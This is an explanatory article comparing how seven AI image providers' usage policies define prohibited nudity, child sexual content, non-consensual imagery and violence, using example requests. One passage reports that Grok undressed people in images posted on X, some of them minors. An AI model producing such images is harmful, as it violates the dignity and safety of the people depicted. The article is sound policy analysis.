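# How AI image providers define prohibited content, and why their definitions differ

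## What a content definition is and where providers write it down

AI image generators make pictures from written descriptions or change pictures that users supply. The companies that offer them (providers) publish rules on what users may not make. All the large providers ban sexual images of children and some forms of deception. Their rules differ on nudity, violence, real people, and religious and political pictures, often by only a word or two.

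Midjourney's rule on gore depends on what a picture contains, while Adobe's depends on whether its maker is celebrating the violence. Suppose a history teacher wants a picture of an amputation in an 1860s field hospital, with blood on the table and the severed leg on the floor. Midjourney, a small company that specialises in image generation, forbids it, because its *Community Guidelines* list blood and severed limbs as gore and make no exception for teaching. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, allows the picture, at least on paper. Its user guidelines prohibit users from making content that would "glorify graphic violence or gore" (Adobe, 2026), and a sober scene of surgery does not do that.

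A provider's content definition is the test it uses to decide whether an image, or a request for one, is allowed or prohibited. Several groups of people have to work with the same definition. Users want to know whether a request is allowed before they make it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a survey of 30 developers, describes how engineers use the definition to clean training data and train models to refuse requests. Other engineers use it to build filters, software that checks requests and finished images and blocks those it classifies as prohibited. Moderators need a rule to cite when they close an account.

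These people need different things from the wording. Midjourney's advice to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content" gives a sensible adult a fair idea of what to avoid, but it gives a filter almost nothing to measure. Its rule against "people in showers" is easy to check, but it also covers harmless images, such as a shampoo advertisement showing someone in the shower. Klyman found that some developers across the industry itemise what they prohibit, while others state only a few broad prohibitions.

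The wording also does not determine what happens to a given request. Midjourney warns users that a prompt may break the rules even if the software allows it. The enforced definition, meaning what a model and its filters block in practice, can be looser or stricter than the written one, and companies publish less about it. In 2023, according to a count that Klyman cites, all ten leading developers disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions.

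### The providers and their main policies

Seven providers account for most of the differences worth comparing. Five run their image models on their own servers: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (the part of SpaceX that makes Grok), Midjourney and Adobe. The other two, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters.

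Each provider has one main usage policy, the published rules that a user accepts. Four of these are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) and Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026). The policy for Grok is now under the name SpaceXSI (2026) instead of xAI.

| Provider | Main policy | Date | What it covers |
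|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies | Effective 20 November 2026 | All OpenAI services |
| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Google products that refer to it |
| xAI | SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy | Effective 14 August 2026 | Consumers, developers and businesses |
| Midjourney | Community Guidelines | Undated | All content, including private and deleted images |
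| Adobe | Generative AI User Guidelines | Last updated 15 May 2026 | Generative features in Adobe products |
| Stability AI | Acceptable Use Policy | Effective 31 July 2025 | Services, and weights that users host themselves |
| Black Forest Labs | Usage Policy | Last revised 4 August 2026 | Services, models and derivatives of the models |

OpenAI's policy is the newest, but its rules on images of adults have changed little since October 2025. The *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes concerning the training of rival models, the protection of minors, high-stakes decisions, national security and companies that resell access, but none concerning images of adults. Midjourney does not date its guidelines. ConductAtlas, a service that archives company policies, had recorded no change in them up to its last capture on 21 October 2026.

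The Chinese search company Baidu and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek both had public rules by 2024. Klyman found that both companies forbid content that subverts state power or undermines the state's religious policy, in wording that resembles official Chinese guidance. No American or European policy in the table has a similar ban.

### Where a company's rules sit

The usage policy, whatever its title, is the document that binds the user. Klyman explains that developers make it binding by writing it into the terms of service or a model's licence. It usually covers a company's text and code products as well as its image generator, so it tends to contain little detail about images. OpenAI's policy, for example, has no entry for gore.

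Product guidelines fill some of the gaps. In July 2025, OpenAI published a set for images and video, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). These guidelines require users to get a real person's explicit consent before editing that person's picture, and they let public figures fill in a form to stop the model depicting them. OpenAI's current usage policy is narrower and prohibits using a likeness without consent only where this "could confuse authenticity". It is hard to tell which rule governs a harmless edit to a friend's holiday photograph, because OpenAI's index of its rules, *Terms & policies*, does not list the 2025 guidelines, but its 2026 policy does not expressly withdraw them.

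A system card is a safety report that a company publishes with a model. It is not binding, but it can include categories that the usage policy leaves out. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce prohibited pictures, ran them through the model with all its safeguards on, and counted how many prohibited pictures a user would have seen. It sorted the results by policy area, including a residual group that covers religious figures and religious satire, neither of which appears in the usage policy. OpenAI also reports that it has moved away from matching pictures against a taxonomy, a list of content categories with definitions, and towards judging how likely an output is to do real harm. The list of categories is therefore a poorer guide to what gets through than it used to be. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index already includes a card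 for the successor model, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

Developer documentation is for programmers who build the image model into their own products. Google Cloud lists the codes its filters return when they block something, along with the category each code belongs to. The "Celebrity" category covers photorealistic pictures of famous people, and other categories cover "Vulgar" text and children. Google's usage policy doesn't prohibit photorealistic pictures of celebrities as such, only impersonation meant to deceive. OpenAI's documentation describes two filter settings that developers can choose between, "auto" and the less restrictive "low", so two apps under the same usage policy can block different pictures.

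A company that releases an open-weight model relies mostly on the licence to restrict its use, because people can run the model without going through the company. To download Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user clicks "Agree" to a non-commercial licence and acknowledges the company's acceptable use policy. Black Forest Labs' licence for a sister model also requires users to either run content filters or review the pictures before passing them on. The filters or the reviewer need only look for "unlawful or infringing content", but the acceptable use policy also prohibits pictures for political campaigns, which are usually lawful.

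It is doubtful that anyone can hold users to such terms. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require paying customers to report data such as how many images they generate, but this data doesn't reveal what the images show. Klyman observed that the restrictions in comparable licences had not been tested legally and that few people would be paid to enforce them. He still thought they deter some misuse, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule.

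### Google's two sets of rules

Google has a general policy across its products, which lists what users must not do, and separate *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which list what the model should not produce. Klyman treats these as different kinds of document, an acceptable use policy and a model behaviour policy. The second is a softer commitment, because Google writes that it aspires to have Gemini avoid such outputs but that Gemini will sometimes produce them anyway.

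The split matters because the two lists differ. The general policy has no entry for gore. Its entries on violence cover only content that facilitates or incites it, so the history teacher's picture of nineteenth-century surgery doesn't break that policy. The Gemini guidelines have a heading for violence and gore, under which the model should avoid "excessive blood, gore, or injuries", real or fictional. The picture could break those guidelines if the blood in it counts as excessive.

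The two documents differ more subtly on sexual content. In the general policy, Google illustrates the ban with an example based on purpose, which is content created for pornography or sexual gratification. For the Gemini app, it describes what must not appear, such as graphic sexual acts or body parts shown "in an explicit manner". The general policy also has a separate line for non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude pictures of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent). The Gemini guidelines don't, though their ban on explicit material would cover much of it. The general policy mostly prohibits misleading claims when the user means to deceive, whereas a false disaster alert breaches the Gemini guidelines regardless of intent. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) contains another list, which is shorter than either and again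 leaves out gore.

A company may reasonably want its model to be more cautious than it requires its customers to be, because what a model draws is a different matter from what a person does with a picture. But users run into whichever rule is stricter, and they may have read only the other one.

### Six tests

Providers mainly use six tests to define prohibited content, and they disagree mostly about which tests to apply.

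The simplest test is whether the image shows a prohibited thing. Midjourney's gore list works this way, so it rules out any image that shows a severed limb. A test of explicitness also considers how graphic the image is. Adobe prohibits "explicit nudity" and Stability AI "extreme gore", which implies that some nudity and some gore are acceptable, though neither company provides a scale. Realism is also visible in the image. Black Forest Labs forbids users to "realistically depict" a real person in a sexual, degrading or misleading way without consent, and that clause would not seem to cover a crude cartoon of the same person.

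Some rules depend on the purpose of a picture. Midjourney, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs all prohibit images for political campaigns, which would include a poster for a town council candidate with her face, her name and an honest slogan. Google and Adobe object only if the poster misleads. If a film company ordered an identical poster to hang on a set, none of the providers' campaign rules would apply.

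An image also doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Black Forest Labs has the strictest consent requirement, under which that person's permission must be "verified, documented, and informed". SpaceXSI bars users from altering a real person's image to put that person in an intimate or sexual context. As worded, the rule makes no exception for consent, so it would apply even if the person had signed a permission.

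To apply the last of the six, likely harm, a provider has to predict an image's effects. Adobe prohibits deceptive content "that could lead to real-world harm". Black Forest Labs uses a standard borrowed from law and asks whether a false depiction would probably deceive "a reasonable viewer". SpaceXSI relies more on harm and the law than on any list of things that a picture may not show.

Three of the tests (visibility, explicitness, realism) can be applied by looking at the picture, and the other three depend on facts outside it. A filter has only the prompt, the picture and perhaps the conversation, so it cannot check for a signed release form. A provider that writes a rule about purpose or consent must take the user's word, guess from the phrasing of the request, or quietly substitute a visible feature for the real test. One developer seems to have run into such a substitution. A post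 on Google's developer forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, reports that Google's filter stopped a service from making videos of a celebrity artist who had signed a licence agreement for them. This is one side's account of one case, and it concerns video, but it is consistent with a filter that responds to who is shown.

### The context exception

Some providers include a context exception, a clause that allows otherwise prohibited content for purposes such as education, art, science or news. Google's is the broadest in the group. In the last line of its general policy, Google says it "may make exceptions" for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

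The clause used to be narrower and arguably better for the user. In Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), it applied only to sexual content, but it was part of the definition of what was banned. Content created for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes was not included in the ban, so a user with such a purpose was within the rules. Since December 2024 the clause has applied to every rule in the policy, but Google now decides whether to make an exception for a user with a good purpose. When Google announced the change in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it also mentioned journalistic uses, a word the policy doesn't contain, and stated that its enforcement would stay the same. The technology site 9to5Google remarked at the time that Google "doesn't get more specific than that", and the clause still gives no examples. For the Gemini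 app, Google is even vaguer, saying that context matters and that it considers "multiple factors".

The other companies have no general clause of this kind. Adobe's rule on gore partly serves as one, since it bans glorifying gore and so leaves room for surgeons and historians. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to particular partners after reviewing the partner, the use and the safeguards. That may suit a government agency, but it is no use to a teacher who needs an image at short notice. Midjourney has no exception for context, and it reserves the right to act against users who violate "the spirit of these guidelines" without breaking any explicit rule.

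Google decides whether the exception applies, initially through software. The model may refuse a request, or a filter may block it. Google Cloud documents codes for the category of violation but none for a purpose that might excuse it. On its help page about the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google explains that it finds violations through automated systems and human review, and that users can appeal if it restricts their accounts. The page has no procedure for claiming an educational or artistic purpose. A teacher whose image is blocked but whose account isn't restricted therefore has nothing to appeal, though she can reword the prompt and try again.

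## Nudity and sexual content

All the large providers restrict sexual images, and their policies use much the same words: "nude", "sexual", "explicit", "erotic" and "pornographic". These words cover different sets of images. A ban on nudity covers a medical diagram of a naked body, which a ban on pornography would allow, but it doesn't cover pornographic images in which everyone is dressed.

Like Google, OpenAI has two relevant sets of rules. Its usage policy contains very little about sexual pictures of adults. OpenAI gives a fuller rule in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety report on the image generator it built into ChatGPT in March 2025.

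| Provider and document | Wording on adults | Test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policy | "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" | Prohibited thing; consent |
| OpenAI, 2025 image rules | "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery" | Whether the picture is erotic |
| Google, general policy | "content created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification"; non-consensual intimate imagery | Purpose; consent |
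| Google, Gemini app | Graphic sexual acts; "sexual body parts in an explicit manner"; "pornography or erotic content" | Explicitness, weighed against context |
| SpaceXSI | "Undressing or nudifying real persons"; likenesses shown "in a pornographic manner" | Whether the person is real |
| Midjourney | "nudity, sexual organs, fixation on such things, sexualized imagery, fetishes", people in showers or on toilets | Prohibited thing |
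| Adobe | "pornographic material or explicit nudity" | Explicitness |
| Stability AI | "sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence"; "illegal pornographic content"; non-consensual intimate imagery | Prohibited thing; legality; consent |

Stability AI doesn't mention nudity. But its list appears under a heading that prohibits sexually explicit content in general, and the list begins with "This includes", so a very explicit nude might break the rule without showing any sexual act.

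Midjourney's list has become vaguer. In an earlier version of its guidelines, Midjourney told users to avoid "fixation on naked breasts" and "sexual imagery". The first phrase is now "fixation on such things", which could mean any nudity. The second is now "sexualized imagery", which also covers an ordinary subject that the user has made sexual, such as a nurse in a very tight uniform.

### Three requests

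Three requests show how much these rules differ. An art student asks for a new Renaissance-style oil painting of Venus lying naked on a bed. A nurse asks for a leaflet diagram of breast self-examination, which has to show a woman's bare chest with arrows for how the fingers move. A man uploads a photograph he found on social media of a woman he doesn't know, and asks for her winter coat to be replaced with a bikini.

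On the wording alone, the answers look like this:

| Provider | Venus | Breast diagram | Bikini edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably yes | Yes | Probably no |
| Google | Probably yes | Yes | Unclear |
| SpaceXSI | Yes | Yes | Probably no |
| Midjourney | No | No | Probably no |
| Adobe | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stability AI | Probably yes | Yes | Unclear |

Midjourney makes no exception for context, so it refuses both the student and the nurse because their pictures contain nudity. This is hard on the nurse, but she can tell before asking that Midjourney will refuse.

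Adobe bans "explicit nudity" and "pornographic material", but users can't tell whether a diagram of the breast or a painting of Venus is allowed, because "explicit nudity" has two natural readings. It could mean nudity shown fully and clearly. That would count against the diagram more than the painting, since the diagram needs to show the whole breast, while a painted Venus often covers herself with a hand or a cloth. It could also mean sexual nudity, in which case the diagram is allowed and the painting very likely is too. The sexual reading fits better with "pornographic material", but under that reading "explicit nudity" adds little to the ban on pornography, and it is unclear why Adobe included it.

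Under Google's general policy, whether the student may generate the Venus depends on the purpose. Two people could enter the same prompt and receive the same picture, but only the one who wanted it for sexual gratification would have broken the rule. For the Gemini app, Google weighs educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses, so the student and the nurse both have a good case for getting their images, but approval is not guaranteed.

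OpenAI's usage policy does not prohibit a nude painting of Venus, but the 2025 image rules would if the painting counts as erotic, as many Renaissance nudes were meant to be. Stability AI's policy allows both the painting and an anatomical diagram, because neither shows sexual activity. It might not allow images for a nurse's leaflet on contraception, however, because it prohibits content "relating to" sexual intercourse and makes no exception for teaching.

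The bikini edit raises a different problem, the woman's lack of consent. The picture shows no nudity or sexual activity, and hardly anyone would object if she had posed for it herself. Adobe's rule on nudity and Google's rule for Gemini test how explicit an image is, so they don't address this problem. OpenAI, Google and Stability AI all prohibit some form of non-consensual intimate content, but none of their policies defines "intimate", and it isn't obvious that a picture of someone in a swimsuit qualifies.

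OpenAI's rule on likenesses that could confuse people probably covers realistic edits of real photographs, since they could easily mislead someone. Black Forest Labs can likewise apply its rule against misleading depictions of real people without having to decide whether a bikini is sexual.

SpaceXSI prohibits "undressing" real people, which would include removing all of a woman's clothes in an image. Midjourney forbids pictures of real people that "could be used to harass" them. It also threatens "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people with its Editor, the tool for changing existing images. For such images, Adobe and Stability AI can rely only on general clauses about privacy rights, and what those clauses cover depends on local law.

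### Nude, sexual, explicit, pornographic

In ordinary English, "nude" describes what a picture shows, "sexual" what it is about, "explicit" how much it shows, and "pornographic" roughly what it is for. A picture can have any one of these properties without the others.

The nurse's diagram contains nudity but is not sexual, whereas a picture of a dressed couple in a suggestive pose is. A textbook illustration of childbirth is highly explicit but not pornographic. The wording of the Gemini rule on sexual body parts would prohibit it, so it is allowed only if Google takes its scientific purpose into account. A soft-focus pin-up with a bedsheet covering the model is made solely to arouse, so it falls under Google's general ban on content made for sexual gratification. Because it contains no explicit nudity, Adobe would object only if it considered the image pornographic.

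The word "pornographic" causes the most trouble because providers use it in different senses. Google's general policy uses it to describe a purpose, SpaceXSI uses it to describe a manner of depicting someone, and Adobe uses it to describe a type of material. Stability AI adds the word "illegal", so the meaning depends on the country. The same picture could therefore be pornography under one policy and not under another, even if everyone agreed on what it showed.

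OpenAI and Google both use the word "erotic" in their rules for images, but it does little to clarify what is prohibited. People have argued for centuries over whether particular nudes are erotic or merely beautiful, and many are both. A filter has to make that judgment to enforce a rule against erotic imagery.

These words don't clearly cover pictures that are revealing without being nude. An online shop might, for example, want a lingerie advertisement showing a woman who doesn't exist. Adobe, Stability AI and SpaceXSI have no rule that plainly forbids it. Google's rules probably don't forbid it either, since the advertisement's purpose is to sell underwear. Whether OpenAI's 2025 rule forbids it depends on how erotic it is. At Midjourney, the shop has to guess whether a moderator would find the picture "sexualized". A moderator probably would, since Midjourney's guidelines forbid pictures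 of people in showers even when nothing shows.

### Invented adults

Google, Midjourney and Adobe all prohibit pornography, whether or not the person in it exists. Stability AI prohibits any picture of a sexual act. The xAI policy is the most permissive of the group on this point, mainly because of what it leaves out.

Apart from its rule on children, every clause on sexual content in the SpaceXSI policy is about the "likeness" of a person or about "real persons". These clauses appear under a heading about violations of privacy and the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. An invented person has neither right, so the written rules don't prohibit pornographic pictures of an invented adult who doesn't resemble anyone real, provided that such pictures are legal where the user lives.

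The previous wording was slightly less clear. The policy that took effect in January 2025 (xAI, 2025) listed the ban on pornographic likenesses separately from the item on privacy, so a cautious reader could have taken "persons" to include imaginary ones. Moving the clause under privacy makes that reading much harder to defend.

The policy doesn't expressly permit pornography of invented adults, and Grok may still refuse to generate it. The policy also requires users to respect the company's guardrails and not bypass its safeguards.

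OpenAI's usage policy covers almost as little. It prohibits sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, but not an ordinary sex scene between two fictional adults. Judging by the binding policies alone, OpenAI is close to xAI and far from Google. The 2025 image rules put it nearer to Google, because OpenAI wrote there that it aimed to prevent erotic imagery of any kind.

### OpenAI's rules during 2026

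OpenAI's clause on sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content has not changed since October 2025, although for some months the company seemed about to relax its rules on sexual content.

OpenAI nearly changed its rule for text. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When people objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). The company planned to release this "adult mode" in early 2026.

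According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI's unreleased adult mode would have let adults have lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not generate explicit pictures, sound or video. An OpenAI spokesperson described the mode's output as smut rather than pornography. This is another sense of "pornographic", and it seems to depend on the medium, applying to pictures of sex but not to written sex.

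OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, classed erotica as sensitive content that a model may produce in appropriate contexts, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version. It put only sexual content involving minors in the class that a model must never produce. About a month later, OpenAI's rules for image generation aimed to exclude all erotic imagery.

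OpenAI indefinitely shelved ChatGPT's adult mode in March 2026 after two delays and objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* names Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, as one of the executives who spoke against the mode. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

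OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, and the September card for Images 2.5 both state that sexual deepfakes of real people violate the usage policies, and both describe tests on sexual content. Neither repeats or withdraws the 2025 sentence about erotic imagery. The September card also states that OpenAI's safeguards rest on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0. The ban on erotic pictures of invented adults is therefore probably still in force, but users would have to look for it in a safety report on a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

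Even rare kinds of request come up often at OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make four billion images a week with the company's tools.

### Sexual content involving minors

Providers agree most about children. All six companies in the tables prohibit pictures that sexualise them, including those that are permissive about pictures of adults.

The usual term is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which many organisations prefer to "child pornography" because it names the abuse. The policies use the term without defining it. OpenAI (2026) gives working definitions in the model card for its CSAM detection software, where few users would look for them. Its usage policy adds that the material counts "whether or not any portion is AI generated". This wording is meant to rule out the obvious excuse that no real child appears in a generated picture. Thorn's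 *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025), which tracks commitments that AI companies made to the child-protection group, likewise lists AI-generated CSAM among the material that they promised to fight.

Most of the rules go well beyond CSAM in any narrow sense:

- OpenAI prohibits "sexualizing children" and sets the age at under 18. The others refer to children or minors and give no age.
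- Google, for the Gemini app, rules out content that exploits or sexualises children. Its general policy covers anything that "relates to" child sexual abuse or exploitation.
- SpaceXSI prohibits "sexualizing or exploiting children", in four words and without further detail.
- Midjourney prohibits content that "in any way" sexualises minors, and states that this includes generated images as well as real ones.
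- Adobe prohibits depicting minors in a sexual manner, and also prohibits depicting nude minors at all.
- Stability AI prohibits "suggestive depictions of minors", which is a lower threshold than the one it uses for adults.

Adobe's rule differs from the others because a picture can break it without being sexual. Renaissance painters often put a naked infant Cupid next to Venus. If the art student asks for Cupid too, Adobe's rule forbids the painting regardless of what "explicit nudity" means. It would also forbid a drawing of a rash on a baby's bottom for a guide to nappy changing. Adobe may well think that a rule with no room for dispute is worth the loss of such pictures.

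Google's wording is also broad because it covers content that "relates to" child sexual abuse, which includes a helpline poster that a charity might reasonably want to make. Google's general exception for educational purposes and public benefit therefore has a legitimate use even for this ban.

The policies agree less about imaginary children than about real ones. An invented person has no date of birth, and none of the policies explains whether the age in the prompt or the apparent age in the picture decides. Software has to judge age by appearance. In 2025 OpenAI used a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) to look for children in uploaded photographs, because it did not then allow users to edit realistic pictures of them. It set the classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children,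 but about a fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. OpenAI warned that it might mistake young-looking adults for children.

Drawings are even harder to classify. That classifier had only three labels: photorealistic child, photorealistic adult, and no photorealistic person. It would have put a cartoon of a schoolgirl under the third label, along with a picture of a mountain. The cartoon might still have been blocked, because OpenAI had a separate classifier for sexual content involving minors, but that left open the question of which drawings count as depicting children.

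The written rules vary in how clearly they cover cartoons and drawings. Midjourney's phrase "generated images" has to include cartoons, since they are a large part of what people generate there. Adobe's "depict" and Stability AI's "depictions" can refer to drawings as well as photographs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI prohibit sexualising "children" but do not say whether a cartoon character counts as a child. It is surely safer for a user to assume that it does, though that is an interpretation of the rules.

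OpenAI's behaviour supports the strict reading. In November 2026 it offered its new CSAM classifier free to vetted organisations. SafetyKit, an early tester, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A company would be unlikely to advertise that result if it considered such drawings acceptable.

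Yet OpenAI doesn't apply the definition in all of its own tools. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a general moderation model for developers that accepts text and pictures and returns a score for each category of harmful content. The model's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers of this and tells them that the model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. A developer who missed the warning might think the tool had checked a picture against that category when it had checked only the text.

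### Intimate images of real people

Providers also broadly agree that users may not make sexual pictures of a real person who hasn't consented. OpenAI, Google and Stability AI prohibit this by name, as non-consensual intimate imagery or content. Adobe and Midjourney have no clause with that name, but they hardly need one for nude or pornographic pictures, which they prohibit regardless of who is in them. Their rules leave a gap for pictures that humiliate someone who is still partly clothed, as with the bikini edit.

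SpaceXSI now has the most concrete wording of any of them. The xAI policy of January 2025 had only a general clause on privacy and the ban on pornographic likenesses. A picture altered to show a woman in her underwear invades her privacy but isn't clearly pornographic, so a user could have argued that the ban didn't cover it. TechSpot recounts that X users later flooded the site with pictures in which Grok had undressed people, some of them minors. By August 2026, the policy named undressing and nudifying and had added the clause on intimate contexts. "Intimate" covers much more than "pornographic". The new clause also describes what the user does to the photograph, which is easier to recognise than whether the result is pornographic.

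These rules differ in how they treat consent, which their names don't make clear. Suppose an adult performer wants to generate a nude portrait of herself from her own photographs for her own website. The portrait would wrong nobody, but Midjourney forbids it, and Adobe forbids it if the nudity is explicit. Stability AI's rules seem to allow it as long as she isn't performing a sexual act. Black Forest Labs would require verified and documented consent, which she could provide. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't prohibit it, but its 2025 image rules were meant to prevent "any type of sexual deepfakes", apparently with or without consent.

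The SpaceXSI policy may not let a woman generate a nude image of herself, even though it lets her generate pornography of a woman who doesn't exist. Its clause on intimate contexts has no exception for consent. However, the clause comes under the heading on violations of privacy, so she could argue that it doesn't apply because she can't violate her own privacy.

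## Violence and gore

Rules on violence mostly use different tests from rules on nudity. Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) ban explicit nudity entirely but allow gore as long as users don't glorify it. Several other providers also allow almost any violent subject and prohibit only images that promote violence or dwell on it without good reason.

Suppose the designer of a museum exhibition on the Battle of the Somme wants a picture of a trench just after a shell has landed, with two soldiers dead in the mud and a third clutching the bloody stump of his arm. She tries the scene first as an oil painting and then as a photorealistic image. For a second client, a film company, she needs a painted horror film poster of a masked killer with an axe, standing over a severed hand in a pool of blood.

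On the wording alone, the answers look like this:

| Provider and document | Wording on violence | Painting | Photorealistic version | Horror poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policy | "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 image rules | "photorealistic, graphically violent imagery in certain contexts" | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Google, general policy | Content that facilitates "violence or the incitement of violence" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
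| Google, Gemini app | "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional" | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably no |
| SpaceXSI | "promoting critically harming human life" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | "detached body parts of humans or animals, cannibalism, blood", violence, mutilated bodies, pestilence | No | No | No |
| Adobe | "Glorify graphic violence or gore" | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
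| Stability AI | "extreme gore, such as content involving bodily destruction, mutilation, torture or animal abuse" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Black Forest Labs | No general rule; no minors shown in a "violent" manner | Yes | Yes, if labelled | Yes |

Midjourney forbids all three pictures. It would forbid the trench picture even without the blood, because the shell falls under "images of shooting or bombing someone", which Midjourney counts as gore. Read literally, the entry for "detached body parts of humans or animals" also covers a roast leg of lamb. At least one entry has improved. An earlier version of the list, which set the standard at the American film rating PG-13, included "deformed bodies", which could have ruled out a respectful portrait of someone born with a facial difference. The entry is now "mutilated bodies", though that might still exclude a portrait of a veteran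 with severe facial wounds.

SpaceXSI has no rule on gore. For sexual content, it prohibits "depicting" people in certain ways, but for violence it prohibits harming people or promoting serious harm to them. For animals, it prohibits "engaging in" cruelty, and making a picture of a cruel act isn't engaging in cruelty.

Black Forest Labs is nearly as permissive, except about children. Many boys under 18 fought in the First World War, but if the designer made one of her dead soldiers recognisably sixteen, even the oil painting would break its rule against showing minors in a violent manner. The photorealistic version would also need a label, because Black Forest Labs allows deceptive depictions of events only if the user discloses what they are.

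The phrase "such as" makes Stability AI's rule ambiguous. It could mean that all mutilation counts as extreme gore, in which case the rule prohibits the painting because the soldier is missing an arm. Or it could mean that mutilation is only sometimes extreme gore, in which case one wound in a sombre painting is probably acceptable. The second reading better explains why the rule includes the word "extreme", but a museum would be unwise to rely on it.

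OpenAI's usage policy prohibits using its services for violence, which is a rule about conduct rather than imagery. It mentions graphic violent content only in the section on young people, which prohibits exposing minors to such content when it is unsuitable for their age. Whether a graphic image breaks this rule therefore depends on its audience, which can't be determined from the image alone. For example, a museum could generate a graphic painting for adult visitors but break the policy by showing it to a class of eight-year-olds. A history teacher who wants a picture of an amputation could also break it if her pupils are young.

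Google's general policy allows all three pictures, since none of them facilitates or incites violence. The Gemini guidelines are harder to apply. Any accurate picture of a shell wound is shocking, so the museum has to rely on the clause that says Google considers educational and documentary uses. The film company has a weaker case, because the guidelines treat real and fictional violence alike and a horror poster is meant to be sensational. It can still point to an artistic purpose, so a refusal isn't certain.

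### Realism as a test

Whether a subject is real or fictional is separate from whether the image is photorealistic. The oil painting shows a real battle in an unrealistic style, and a photorealistic image can show a zombie. Google's wording for Gemini distinguishes only between real and fictional subjects, so both versions of the trench get the same answer.

OpenAI's 2025 image rules use both distinctions. OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, but aims to prevent photorealistic graphic violence "in certain contexts", without saying which. The same document lists historical exploration and education among the uses OpenAI wants to support, so the museum's photorealistic trench is probably acceptable, but the designer can't be sure.

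Luma AI's *Content Policy* prohibits content depicting "real or realistic graphic violence, gore". This clearly excludes the photorealistic trench. It may or may not exclude the painting and the poster, because the grammar leaves unclear whether "realistic" also applies to "gore".

Adobe also applies a realism test, in a separate and much more detailed policy for content that people publish on its services. Its generative AI guidelines don't refer to that policy, so the policy is only a guide to what Adobe means by the terms in the guidelines. The policy has three grades of gore: mild, moderate and graphic. Large amounts of blood on bodies and clothing count as moderate. Graphic gore means extensive wounds, viscera or mutilated body parts, with "an element of realism", whether the scene is fictional or not. A realistic zombie could therefore count as graphic gore, but a cartoon of the Battle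 of the Somme probably couldn't.

Providers have good reasons to treat realistic violence more strictly than stylized violence. An image that looks like a photograph can pass as evidence. Someone could circulate a realistic picture of a trench in a current war, for example, as proof of an atrocity. Most people also find a photograph of a wound harder to look at than a drawing of one. Realism is also visible in the image, unlike the user's purpose, so software can at least try to assess it.

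But realism is a poor measure of how disturbing a picture is. A ban on photorealistic gore would allow *The Disasters of War*, Francisco Goya's etchings of mutilated prisoners, which are more upsetting than most stills from war films. The worry about false evidence is about deception, which providers can address directly. For the Gemini app, Google excludes inaccurate news about ongoing violence when it puts people's safety at risk. Black Forest Labs' disclosure rule lets the museum keep its photorealistic trench if it adds a caption, whereas a ban based on realism would remove the picture even with one.

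### "Gratuitous" and "glorify"

Violence is gratuitous if there is no good reason for it, so the judgment depends on the picture's purpose, as it does under Google's rule on sexual gratification. A museum has a good reason to show the blood in the trench, but a man who asks for the same picture because he enjoys looking at injured people does not. The term is especially hard to apply to horror, because audiences watch it for the gore, and one could argue that all of it is gratuitous or that none of it is.

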